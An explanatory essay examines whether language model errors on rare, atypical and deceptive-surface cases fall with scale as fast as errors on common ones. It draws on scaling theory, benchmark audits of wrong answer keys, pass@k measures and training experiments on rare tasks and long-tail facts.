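# Do AI errors on rare and hard cases shrink with scale as fast as errors on easy ones?

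## What counts as a hard case, and what it means for errors to shrink

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the words so far, it computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Engineers set these by running the program over trillions of words and adjusting the parameters to improve its predictions. Large language models now write software, pass medical licensing exams and prove mathematical theorems, and on average each generation makes fewer mistakes than the last.

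A model can halve its total errors by becoming nearly perfect on ordinary questions while hardly improving on unusual ones. In a hospital or on a road, errors on unusual cases may cause much of the harm, so it is worth asking separately whether errors on hard cases shrink as fast as errors on easy ones. The answer depends heavily on how we define "hard" and "shrink".

### Scale, training and power laws

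Scale is the size of a model, the size of its training data, and the amount of computation used to train it. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested fourteen models on medical exam questions, and those whose makers publish a size range from 4 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters.

After initial training on general text, developers usually fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples or on human preferences. Many then add reasoning training, in which the model writes out a long chain of thought before answering, a program checks the final answer against a known solution, and the training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. Test-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering, is separate from scale, because the same model can do better by thinking for longer or trying several times.

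Researchers often describe the benefit of scale with a power law, a relation in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. For errors it reads

error = C × N^(−α)

where N is the size of the model, C is a constant and α says how steeply errors fall. A model ten times larger makes 10^α times fewer errors, whatever size one starts from. The exponents can be small. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, fitted a curve of this form to how accurately they could read a problem's difficulty off a model's internal activity. On competition mathematics α came to 0.045, so a tenfold larger model closes only about a tenth of the remaining gap. If errors on easy and hard items each follow a power law, the question about hard cases becomes fairly sharp: is α as large for the hard ones?

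### Four meanings of "hard"

People use "hard" for at least four properties, and an item can have any one of them without the others.

Some items are rare, meaning that items like them seldom appear in the training data or in practice. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) includes a test question that asks for the most populous city within 39 kilometres of Akil, a small town in Mexico. The question is straightforward, and anyone who lives nearby could answer it, but hardly anybody writes about Akil.

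Atypical items belong to a familiar category but do not look like its usual members. For example, some heart attacks cause nausea and tiredness but no chest pain. Emergency departments see such patients regularly, so these cases are atypical but not rare.

A deceptive-surface item resembles a familiar case but has a different right answer. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem about a projectile that explodes in flight. Physics students learn a shortcut for such problems: the explosion does not change the motion of the centre of mass, so the fragments' landing places average out to the spot where the whole projectile would have landed. This works only if the fragments land at the same moment. In this problem they can land at different times, but GPT-5.6-Sol, a leading OpenAI model, used the shortcut in all four of its attempts. The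 *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives a simpler example, a question about an Elvis who was the son of an actor, where the right answer is Perkins but the tempting one is Presley, whose father was not an actor.

Other cases are hard for people, such as adding a 22-digit number to a 20-digit one. Zhou and colleagues estimate that almost 99% of average people would fail at that sum. It is hard only because it is long. The procedure is the one children learn for small numbers, so the sum is neither rare in kind nor misleading.

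A case can have several of these properties at once. A rare disease that looks like flu at first is also deceptive, and most people would find it hard to diagnose.

Questions can be hard for models for different reasons. *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* (2026) reports 15 exam questions that all 60 models in the study missed. Some came from niche subjects such as casino systems, where training data are probably thin. Others had wrong options that closely resembled the right one, or needed several steps of reasoning. Models and people also don't always find the same problems hard. Lugoloobi and Russell trained simple formulas to predict a maths problem's difficulty from a model's internal activity. The best predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with difficulty ratings based on human contestants' results, but only 0.58 with ratings based on other language models'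 results. The two sets contained different problems, which may explain part of the gap. But during reasoning training, the predictions of human difficulty improved while those of model difficulty got worse. The claim that models are improving on hard questions can therefore be true for one meaning of "hard" and false for another.

### Points, ratios and odds

Suppose a new model cuts the error rate on easy items from 10% to 1%, and on hard items from 60% to 30%. Did it improve more on the easy items or the hard ones?

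Errors on hard items fell more in percentage points, dropping 30 points from 60% to 30%, while errors on easy items dropped 9 points from 10% to 1%. As a ratio, errors on easy items fell more, tenfold compared with twofold. They also fell more when measured by the odds of an error, which are the chance of being wrong divided by the chance of being right. Those odds fell 11-fold on easy items, from 10/90 to 1/99, and 3.5-fold on hard items, from 60/40 to 30/70.

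The same thing happens with real scores, in a milder form. Nananukul and Kejriwal compared a smaller and a larger model from each of six companies. All twelve did worse on MedBullets, a set of clinical cases for doctors preparing for their board exams, than on MedQA-USMLE, which comes from the US licensing exam. The table shows the average error rates next to the invented example.

| | Easy items (invented) | Hard items (invented) | MedQA-USMLE (easier) | MedBullets (harder) |
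|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, weaker → stronger | 10% → 1% | 60% → 30% | 16.4% → 7.6% | 28.7% → 15.3% |
| Fall in percentage points | 9 | 30 | 8.8 | 13.4 |
| Errors fall by a factor of | 10 | 2 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Odds of error fall by a factor of | 11 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.2 |

The larger models improve more on the harder exam when measured in points, but slightly less when measured by ratio or odds. That slight difference is weak evidence because MedBullets has only 303 questions and most of the difference comes from Meta's pair, whose smaller model is an old one from 2024. Without that pair, errors fall by almost the same factor on both exams, 1.86 and 1.83.

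The right measure depends on the purpose. Percentage points suit a hospital manager who wants to count harmed patients. If 5% of cases are hard, the invented model makes 15 fewer errors on hard cases and about 86 fewer on easy ones per thousand cases of all kinds. But percentage points mislead when we compare how fast errors shrink, because an error rate that starts at 10% cannot fall by 30 points. The ratio fits the power law, where "as fast" means "by the same factor for each step up in scale".

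Ratios of error rates can also understate progress on hard items. In the simplest version of item response theory, a statistical method from exam design, the odds of a right answer depend only on the gap between the test-taker's ability and the item's difficulty, so a gain in ability cuts the odds of error by the same factor on every item. In the invented example, applying the 11-fold cut in odds to the hard items would lower their error rate from 60% to 12%, a fivefold fall, compared with a tenfold fall on the easy items. So when hard items start with very high error rates, their ratio should lag somewhat even if the model improves equally on everything. The hard items in the example ended at 30%, well above 12%, so they lagged on this stricter measure too. Once error rates are down to a few per cent, the two measures give nearly the same result.

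As errors shrink, hard cases can also make up a larger share of those that remain. If 5% of cases are hard, the old model errs on 12.5% of all cases (9.5% easy and 3% hard), so hard cases account for 24% of its errors. The new model errs on 2.45% of all cases (0.95% easy and 1.5% hard), and the hard share is 61%. The new model makes about a fifth as many errors overall, but most of them are now on unusual cases, so a supervisor who learned where to look for errors by watching the old model would be looking in the wrong place.

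### Tests made from old failures

Test makers often find hard questions by keeping the ones that current models get wrong. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a test of 2,500 expert-level questions, excluded submissions that leading models could answer. Over 70,000 logged attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models got wrong, which then went to human reviewers.

A model's failure on a question is partly bad luck. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of a thousand questions correctly. If we test it once and keep only the 500 or so questions it missed, its score on this new "hard" test is zero. If we run the same model on them again, it scores about 50%. A new model of equal ability would also score about 50%, which would look like a breakthrough. *Humanity's Last Exam* reports a small version of this effect. Models still scored a few per cent on the finished test, which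 the paper attributes to randomness in their answers, and it warns that "small inflections close to zero accuracy are not strongly indicative of progress".

*Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) calculates how much a model's score falls when the model is on the panel used to select the test questions. It considers tests that keep a question only if fewer than half of the panel solve it. A model's result affects the selection only when the rest of the panel is exactly at the threshold. The question then stays if the model fails it and is dropped if the model solves it, so the model's own result can never raise its score. On a set of programming tasks, being on an eight-model panel lowered a model's score by 4.07 points, compared with 0.39 points for a panel of 96. Panel members still lost 1.24 points when they were scored on separate answers, which were given to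 reworded tasks and not used in the selection. A later model that was never on the panel avoids this loss, so a few points of its lead over panel members may be an artefact. *Humanity's Last Exam* used a much stricter filter, so Li's figures do not apply to it directly.

A few points cannot explain a large rise in scores, but they could easily exceed the difference between the rates of progress on hard and easy items, because the filter lowers old models' scores only on the items labelled hard. A safer method is to define hard cases without using any model, for instance by a town's population or by how many exam candidates answered a question correctly.

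### Wrong answer keys

Filtering by failure also keeps questions whose official answer is wrong, because a good model will "fail" them every time. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found this pattern with 18 older language models. When they filtered out the questions that were easy for a model, the remaining ones included too many on which human annotators disagreed about the answer.

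Wrong answer keys keep the measured error rate above zero, however good the model is. If one hard question in five has a wrong key, and no model ever matches a wrong key by luck, even a perfect model will show an error rate of 20%. A model that errs on half of the correctly keyed questions will show 60%, and one that errs on an eighth of them will show 30%. These are the same figures as for the hard items in the invented example above, but here the true error rate fell fourfold while the measured rate only halved.

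Several audits suggest that floors of this sort are common, at least among the questions that strong models keep missing:

- Of the 3,076 medical questions in Nananukul and Kejriwal's study, 107 defeated all twelve main models. On 94 of these, at least eight models gave the same "wrong" answer. A newer model that checked the keys judged 65 of the 107 wrong, outdated or ambiguous, against 60 of the 445 questions on which the four best models disagreed.
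- In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 programming tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that rejected working solutions.
- Physicists working with Ansari and colleagues traced 308 apparent errors on six physics tests. They blamed the question or its official answer for 194, the automatic grader for 95 and the model for 19. One grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had the same quantity written as √6P/18.

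The physics audit also shows roughly how much an error floor set by flawed questions can distort a comparison. On the physics part of *Humanity's Last Exam*, the mid-sized model Qwen3.8-27B originally made 1.4 times as many errors as GPT-5.6-Sol. After the clean-up, it made 2.9 times as many. This increase overstates the distortion, because the physicists removed flawed questions only from those GPT-5.6-Sol had failed, which was bound to help GPT-5.6-Sol most. Estimates of how many questions are flawed also differ. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports wrong or unphysical official answers for 16 of 99 physics questions from the same exam, whereas Ansari and colleagues faulted 86 of 202, but they also counted ambiguous wording and missing assumptions.

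Wrong answer keys explain only some of the errors that persist. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistics exams, checked every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly and found only two wrong keys. The other questions were difficult, relied on an image, or made no sense without a neighbouring question. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports that bad questions caused most of the apparent errors on most of the older tests it examined, but that almost every model of the time still made mistakes on simple questions after the tests were cleaned. Flawed tasks can also produce false successes. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a newer programming test, are broken. Models still reached 80.3% on it, so they must pass some of the broken tasks, and in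 some of those the tests were too lax to catch an incomplete fix.

Researchers can find wrong answer keys without rereading every question. Land and Daniel M. (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the answers of 114 models to flag suspicious items in seven tests. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or a matter of opinion, compared with 3% of the rest. They also traced some errors to older datasets whose labels the test makers had copied unchanged.

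### One try or many

A model can answer the same question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next, because most systems pick their words partly at random. An error rate therefore needs a rule for handling repeated tries. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, sets out the usual measures. Pass@1 is the chance of being right on a single try, pass@k is the chance of being right on at least one of k tries, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance of being right on all k.

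Two models can have the same pass@1 of 50% but different patterns of error. Model A has an even chance on every question, while model B always solves one half of the questions and never the other. Over four tries, A's chance of solving a question at least once (pass@4) is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%, and its chance of solving it every time (pass^4) is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. For B, both figures are 50%. B has a block of hard cases that it cannot solve, whereas A can solve any question but none reliably. A's figures assume that tries on the same question are independent, and *ReliabilityBench* (2026) cautions that in practice they often are not.

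Real systems show large gaps between solving a task once and solving it every time. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a test of 507 office tasks with 20 tries each, Kimi-K3 solved 93.89% of the tasks at least once and 17.60% every time. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single tries, with 58.31%, but solved 46.89% of the tasks on all 20. If it had the same 58.31% chance of solving every task, it would succeed on all 20 tries for only about one task in 50,000, so Astra is much closer to model B. Models are also unreliable on tasks that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) consists of such tasks, and models solve nearly all of them at least once but not every time.

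For hard cases, the choice of scoring rule can change the conclusion. Pass@k is the fair measure when someone can check the answers and keep a correct one, as a programmer can by running tests. A patient gets one diagnosis, so the relevant measure is pass@1, or pass^k if the model must diagnose the same kind of patient repeatedly.

### Three possible patterns

In the invented model above, 5% of cases are hard. If its error rate on easy cases falls tenfold as it grows, its error rate on hard cases may fall more slowly, as it did above, from 60% to 30%. Hard cases then make up most of the remaining errors. The hard-case rate may also fall as fast as the easy-case rate, or faster. A tenfold fall would take it to 6% and leave hard cases with the same 24% share of all errors as before. Or it may stay at 60%, which would raise that share to 76%, or even rise with scale, which researchers call inverse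 scaling. The overall error rate alone would hardly show which of these was happening, because it drops from 12.5% to 2.45% when hard-case errors fall slowly, to 1.25% when they keep pace, and to 3.95% when they do not fall at all.

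## What theory and small training experiments predict

The average error of a family of models can fall smoothly with size even if the error on each skill drops suddenly, because the drops can come at different sizes for different skills. If errors on the rarest skills drop last, errors on rare cases may stay high until the models are large enough and then fall quickly, rather than shrink slowly throughout.

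### Skills learned in order of frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, make three assumptions about what a language model learns. First, its knowledge comes in separate pieces, such as a fact, a rule of grammar or a method for adding numbers, and the model either has a piece or lacks it. They call these pieces quanta; "skills" will do here. Second, some skills are useful more often than others, and training picks up the most useful ones first. Third, the frequency with which skills are useful follows a power law. If we number the skills from the most used to the least used, the share of predictions that need skill number k is

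p(k) ∝ k^(−(α+1))

where α is a positive number that describes how quickly use tails off.

The quantity to explain is the loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the word that actually comes next. Suppose each prediction needs exactly one skill, and the loss on it is b before the model has the skill and a afterwards. A model with the first n skills then has an average loss of

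L(n) = a + (b − a) × (share of predictions that need a skill beyond number n)

That share is the sum of p(k) over all k greater than n. The sum is close to the area under the curve k^(−(α+1)) from n onwards, which is n^(−α)/α. So

L(n) − a ∝ n^(−α)

The left-hand side is the reducible loss, the part that learning can remove, and it follows a power law in the number of skills.

Two more assumptions relate the number of skills learned to model size and data. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, a model ten times larger holds ten times as many skills, and the reducible loss falls as a power of model size with the same exponent, α. If a model needs a fixed number of examples, τ, to learn a skill, the last skill it learns from D training examples is the one that appears in them about τ times. Solving D × p(n) = τ gives n ∝ D^(1/(α+1)), so the exponent for data is slightly smaller,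 α/(α+1).

### Sudden drops under a smooth average

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial dataset to see whether real networks can behave like this. Each example is a string of 100 random bits, preceded by a marker that identifies one of 500 subtasks. Each subtask has its own fixed set of three positions in the string, and the right answer is whether those positions contain an odd or even number of ones. The network has to learn the positions from examples. They set α to 0.4, which makes the rarest subtask about 6,000 times rarer than the most common one, and trained small networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons.

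The average loss fell roughly as a power law with network size, amount of data and length of training. On any single subtask, however, the loss stayed flat, sometimes for most of the run, and then fell almost to zero. These drops generally came earlier for more common subtasks, and there were enough of them at different times to make the average look smooth.

The exponents did not match the theory exactly. The networks took about 6.5 times as many training steps to learn a subtask that was ten times rarer, instead of the predicted ten times as many.

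### What rarity costs

To apply the theory to language, we need a realistic value of α. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia, a family of open language models, and estimated α at 0.083 from the six smaller models they tested. They left out the largest model, which did not fit the trend.

With this value, a skill ten times rarer than the last one a model has learned sits 10^(1/1.083), or about 8.4, times further down the list, so a model needs about 8.4 times as many parameters to hold everything up to and including it. It also needs ten times as much data for the skill to appear as often as the last one. Making the model 8.4 times larger lowers the reducible average loss by only about 16%, because 8.4^(−0.083) is about 0.84. A skill a thousand times rarer takes nearly 600 times the parameters.

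The same figure also implies that about 84% of the model's remaining reducible loss comes from skills more than ten times rarer than the next one it will learn. Most of the remaining errors are therefore a long way from being corrected, even if the model is improving steadily.

The table shows results for a model with α = 0.083 as it grows. Each common item needs one of the 1,000 most used skills, and each rare item needs one of the next 99,000. The model gets an item wrong whenever it lacks the skill.

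| Skills learned | Errors on all items | Errors on common items | Errors on rare items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 24% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 54% | 0% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 44% | 0% | 45% |
| 100,000 | 37% | 0% | 0% |

Overall error falls by the same factor at every step, as a power law requires. But only errors on common items fall between the two smallest models, and only errors on rare items fall between the two largest. In the quantization model, rare items therefore have no fixed exponent to compare with the exponent for common items, because the comparison depends on which model sizes we look at.

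The pattern is less clear in real language. When Michaud and colleagues tracked the loss on individual words across the Pythia models, they found some sudden drops, but on most words the loss fell at several model sizes. One explanation is that predicting a typical word draws on many skills. Another, which they admit may be simpler, is that the models learn gradually and there are no separate skills. They also tried to identify skills directly by grouping words on which the smallest Pythia model seemed to use the same internal mechanisms. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of −1.24, compared with the theory's prediction of −1.08. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory but is only a weak test of it.

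In text, rare things are often complicated too, so it is hard to tell whether rarity or complexity causes the errors. In some board games, however, the rarer positions are easier. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, studied AlphaZero, a program that learns a game by playing against itself. In Connect Four, the opening positions come up constantly and most later positions hardly ever. Their frequencies follow Zipf's law, a power law in which the tenth most common item is roughly a tenth as common as the first. The later positions are also much easier because fewer moves remain, and a conventional solver works them out far faster. Yet the trained networks predicted the winner less accurately in the rare, easy positions than in the common, difficult ones, so frequency affected accuracy more than difficulty did. The loss rose gradually with rarity, with no sudden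 jump, probably because a board position is not a separate skill.

In two other games, Oware and Checkers, Neumann and Gros found inverse scaling, meaning that beyond a certain size, larger networks played worse. In Oware, the large networks were better at endgames but worse at openings, which matter more for winning. The largest network learned openings fairly well early in training, then lost some of that ability. Neumann and Gros suspect this happened because the values of opening positions keep shifting as the program's play changes, while those of endgame positions hardly change. The quantization model cannot produce this result because it assumes that networks never lose what they have learned.

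### Why small models lose what they learn about rare tasks

Forgetting is central to the account in Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), *Why Larger Models Learn More*. They wanted to know whether a small model could match a larger one if it simply trained for long enough. The usual formula for loss suggests not. It has the form

L = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of data and the other symbols are constants. Unlimited data removes the last term but leaves A/N^α, so there is a level below which a small model never gets. This is only a heuristic, as Huang and colleagues say themselves, since nobody knows that the formula holds for unlimited data. It also leaves open what the small model fails to learn.

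They looked for the answer in a mixture of 32 regression tasks, in which a network predicts numbers from other numbers. Each task depends on its own set of features, which are patterns in the input, and some features account for more of the answer than others. The network has to pass all the tasks through one shared layer that has room for a limited number of features. Huang and colleagues prove that the best possible network keeps the features with the highest utility, where

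utility = frequency of the task × strength of the feature

In a hypothetical mixture of two tasks, one makes up 95% of the examples and the other 5%, and the features of each have strengths 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's five strongest features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.059 and 0.038, while the rare task's strongest feature has a utility of 0.05. A network with room for four features therefore uses all four on the common task, which removes 87% of the error on that task and none on the rare one. A network with room for five also includes the rare task's strongest feature, and that one feature removes 61% of the rare task's error.

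The trained networks behaved as the rule predicts. Wider networks gained most on the infrequent tasks because they had already learned the frequent ones. On tasks that did not fit, error stayed near the level achieved by always guessing the average, even when training lasted ten times longer. However, frequency alone did not determine the order in which the networks learned features. In one version of the experiment, the rarest task was also the most complex, with its answer spread more evenly over many features. Its third feature was strong enough that the networks learned it before some weaker features of more frequent tasks.

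These small networks could have learned any of the tasks, but competition from the other tasks stopped them. After each batch of examples, training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the error on that batch. A task causes large adjustments only while the network still makes errors on it. In a wide network, the frequent tasks are soon almost solved and their adjustments become tiny, so whatever the network has learned about a rare task stays in place until the next rare example arrives. A narrow network never finishes learning the frequent tasks, and their continuing adjustments overwrite what it has learned about the rare one. For the simplest case, one neuron and two tasks, Huang and colleagues show that what the network retains of the rare task shrinks exponentially with the number of common batches between rare batches.

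They tested this by changing only when the rare task appeared. They withheld it for up to 1,280 steps and then supplied all the missed examples in a single batch, so its overall frequency stayed the same. Narrow networks improved on the rare task after each batch but lost the improvement before the next one. Wide networks kept part of the improvement and built on it. Longer gaps did some damage at every width, but much more in the narrow networks.

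### Do more examples substitute for a larger model?

The regression networks are toy models, so Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with OLMo, an open language model. They trained it at five sizes, from 4 million to 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of ordinary text and inserted examples of invented tasks into this text.

The first task uses 100 unrelated tokens, each with a hidden number from 0 to 99. An example consists of two of these tokens followed by a third that shows whether the first has the lower number. In "address analyze pony", "pony" means that "address" has the lower number. There are 10,000 possible pairs, and the models trained on half of them. To get the other half right, a model has to work out the hidden order rather than just memorise the training pairs. In the second task, the final token is the one whose number equals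 the sum of the first two tokens' numbers, ignoring hundreds.

The larger models learned both tasks at lower frequencies than the smaller ones did, and succeeded on the unseen pairs as well as the training pairs. Spacing mattered here too, as bunching the same number of examples into every hundredth batch gave worse results than spreading them evenly. The researchers also measured how far the adjustments caused by ordinary text pointed in the direction that mattered for the comparison task, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average was 0.10 in the model with 20 million parameters, with large swings from batch to batch, and practically zero in the model with 1 billion.

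Each batch in these runs held about 4 million tokens. When a batch contained between 10 and 100 comparison examples, models of every size were about equally good at the comparison task at a given level of general language ability. The larger models' only advantage was that they reached that level with less training. When each batch contained only one example, the smaller models fell behind one after another, and each levelled off at its own loss. So for this task, a tenfold increase in frequency removed the small models' lasting disadvantage. Training longer on the same mixture does not have the same effect, at least in the regression experiment, where the small networks made no progress on the tasks they lacked the capacity for.

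If someone needs a model to handle a rare case they already know about, adding examples of it may be cheaper than building a larger model, as Huang and colleagues point out. But even in their own results, added examples can't always replace scale. On the addition task, only the larger models that also saw frequent examples learned to add unseen pairs. And nobody can add examples of a case they haven't thought of, so scale may be the only one of the two remedies available there.

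The quantization model and the overwriting account make different predictions about small models. In the quantization model, a skill needs a certain number of examples, and more data of the same kind will eventually supply them, provided there are spare parameters. In the overwriting account, learning the skill also depends on how far apart the examples are and whether the model has retained anything from the last one. The spacing experiments favour the overwriting account on this point.

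### Why rare examples may have to be memorised

Even a model with ample capacity faces a problem with examples unlike any others in its training data. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, observes that large datasets contain many kinds of example that appear only once. Suppose a collection of bird photographs has a single picture of a bird from an odd angle. One example is not enough to tell whether it represents a small but real group of pictures that will turn up again, or is a freak or a labelling mistake.

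A learner that ignores all such pictures fails on every real group among them. If it memorises them all, it also stores some useless examples, but these do little harm because similar pictures are unlikely to come up later. Feldman proves that memorising is necessary for near-optimal accuracy when the group frequencies have a long tail, meaning that groups expected to appear about once in the dataset together make up a substantial share of all cases. Here, a model has memorised an example's label if it gives that label after training on the full dataset, but probably would not have done so if that example had been left out.

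Feldman's numerical illustration has 50,000 kinds of example with Zipf frequencies, a dataset of 50,000 examples, and ten possible labels. About 17% of the examples are the only ones of their kind in the dataset. A model that does not fit them is about 7 percentage points less accurate than the best possible model, which errs about 15% of the time. The best model's errors fall on kinds that do not appear in the dataset. Scaling cannot remove these errors unless it includes more data, because in this setting the other kinds provide no information about the correct label for an unseen kind.

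Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, checked the idea on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained 2,000 networks, each on a random 70% of the pictures, and compared the networks trained on a given picture with those that were not. For about 32% of the pictures, training on the picture raised the chance of labelling it correctly by at least 30 percentage points. Removing these pictures from the training set lowered accuracy on new pictures by about 3.4 points, against 2.6 points for a random set of the same size. They also found 1,298 test pictures, about 2.6% of the test set, on which accuracy depended markedly on a single training picture. Memorised examples therefore help with new cases, but only modestly more than random ones.

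*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, a 2025 survey, reports that studies of images and language support Feldman's theory, but says it is unclear how far the theory applies beyond its theoretical setting. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that the benefit of memorisation may be wider than Feldman supposed, because a model that has memorised rare features can also combine them. The theory still gives a reason to be careful with methods that limit memorisation, such as compressing a model to make it cheaper to run or training it so that it cannot reveal personal data, because it implies that they can reduce accuracy more on uncommon groups than on common ones. Average accuracy would largely hide this difference.

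### Repeated attempts and the spread of difficulty

Problems also differ in how likely a given model is to solve them on a single try, and this spread determines how much a model gains from trying again. Let p be the chance of success on one try. If the tries are independent, the chance that all k of them fail is

(1 − p)^k

which falls exponentially. At p = 50%, ten tries leave a failure rate of 0.1%. Averaged over many problems, however, failure often falls much more slowly, as a power law in the number of tries.

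Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, trace the difference to a tail of very hard problems. Suppose p, the chance of solving a problem in one try, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across problems. The average failure rate after k tries is then 1/(k + 1), or about 9% after ten tries and 1% after a hundred. Because the easy problems are soon solved, the hardest 1% of problems account for about 64% of the failures that remain after a hundred tries.

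They prove a general version of this. For large k, the average failure rate falls as k^(−b) if the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), and under mild conditions only then. A smaller b means that a larger share of problems are nearly impossible and that further tries help less. On 128 competition maths problems, the failure rate of Pythia models likewise fell exponentially on each problem but as a power law on average. The theory therefore makes a definite prediction for test-time compute: failures fall more slowly on hard problems than on easy ones, because a problem's rate of decline depends on p.

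Training can change p, and so it can change the tail. Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, analyses a model simple enough to solve on paper, in which only the last layer of a network learns. The right answer to each item varies at random around an average, and for some items it varies a great deal. A try counts as a success if it comes close enough to the target. Failure after k tries then falls roughly as k^(−β_eff), with

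β_eff = min{β, γ}

The number β depends only on how many items have highly variable answers. The number γ depends on training and rises as the model's average error falls. Early in training, γ is smaller than β because many items are hard only for lack of training. More training takes these items out of the tail, which makes each extra try more effective. Once γ passes β, further training still lowers the failure rate somewhat, but it no longer makes the rate fall faster with more tries. The practical advice is to put resources into training until the curve stops getting steeper, and into extra tries after that.

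Levi found the predicted rise and levelling-off in two small experiments. One used photographs whose labels people disagree on to different degrees, and the other trained a small language model on up to 6,309 worked solutions to school maths problems, written by a larger model. The analysis keeps the network's design fixed, and Levi notes that a stronger model may find the same task simpler, which would move the limit, so β is not a ceiling on what larger models can do. The difficulty behind β comes from variation in the right answer itself, which makes it more like an ambiguous exam question than a rare disease with a clear diagnosis. Like pass@k in general, the calculation is useful only where someone can pick out a correct answer.

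### From designed rarity to real hard cases

The largest model in these training experiments has about 4.7 billion parameters, whereas the public models in the medical exam study by Nananukul and Kejriwal go up to 1.6 trillion. A task that is too hard for a network with 20 million parameters may be trivial for one with a trillion. Huang and colleagues also did not test models trained for unusually long on very large amounts of text. The mechanism could still apply to much rarer tasks in such models, but we can't tell from the experiments how rare those tasks would have to be.

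The researchers also chose how often each task occurred, and in the regression experiment they made sure the tasks shared no features. Real rare cases usually overlap with common ones. A doctor who has never met a certain disease can work out part of the answer from general physiology. A language model may do something similar, in which case rarity would hurt performance less than the calculations above suggest. The overlap can also cause errors when the common case suggests the wrong answer.

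None of these experiments tests that second possibility. In the odd-or-even dataset, a marker identifies the subtask. In the regression experiment, the network has a separate output stage for each task, and the researchers select the right one. Neither network has to identify which kind of case it has been given, which is the main difficulty with deceptive-surface items. GPT-5.6-Sol presumably had the physics it needed for the exploding projectile but used the familiar shortcut anyway. A model could therefore acquire every rare skill on the list and still fail by applying a common skill where a rare one is needed.

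The obvious next step in studying rarity itself is to count how often something occurs in real training text and compare that count with how well models perform on it. This is hardly possible for skills, which can appear in text in endless forms. It is much easier for facts, where Kandpal and colleagues could count the documents that mention them.

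## How well models know rarely mentioned facts

### Counting the documents behind a fact

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023) examines how often a fact must appear in a language model's training text before the model can recall it. The researchers used trivia questions with short answers, such as which city the poet Dante was born in. They ran an entity linker, a program that recognises which people, places and things a text mentions, over 2.1 terabytes of training text. For each question, they then counted the documents that mention both the subject and the answer, in this case Dante and Florence.

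A document that mentions both doesn't always state the fact. The researchers read one such document for each of 300 questions and found that 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. So the number of documents that state a fact is perhaps a third of the count.

Accuracy rose steeply with the number of relevant documents. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly with around ten relevant documents and more than 55% with around 10,000. Other models, the smallest with 125 million parameters, showed the same pattern. Accuracy also rose with model size. On facts with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM was over four times as accurate as the smallest, which has 560 million parameters. Mallen and colleagues, who made the PopQA test, independently found a similar link. According to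 Kandpal and colleagues, that study used a subject's popularity on Wikipedia to approximate how often it appeared in training text.

People who had the relevant text in front of them were most accurate on the questions with the fewest documents, perhaps because questions about obscure subjects tend to be simple and the subjects' Wikipedia pages short. This result suggests that rare facts are not simply harder.

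Kandpal and colleagues also tested directly whether models know facts because relevant documents appear in their training text. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, chose 100 questions from each frequency range, deleted all the documents relevant to those questions (about 30% of the training text) and trained the model again. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. On questions with few, the first model had already done badly, so accuracy could not fall much further. The experiment is good evidence that repeated mentions produce knowledge of common facts, but it can't show how many mentions a model needs to learn a rare one.

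Facts that are rare in training text may be common knowledge somewhere. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a test in which models ranked American holidays accurately but did much worse on important cultural events in regions with less online presence, such as Sub-Saharan Africa. Models also read text in fragments chosen to suit common words, so an unusual name is often split into many small pieces, which makes it harder to learn.

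### The forecast of a quintillion parameters

On facts with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose by the same number of percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters, which is a logarithmic trend rather than a power law. Extrapolating this trend, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that BLOOM would need more than 10^18 parameters to match the accuracy of people, or of a strong system built for such questions. That is over five million times the size of the largest BLOOM.

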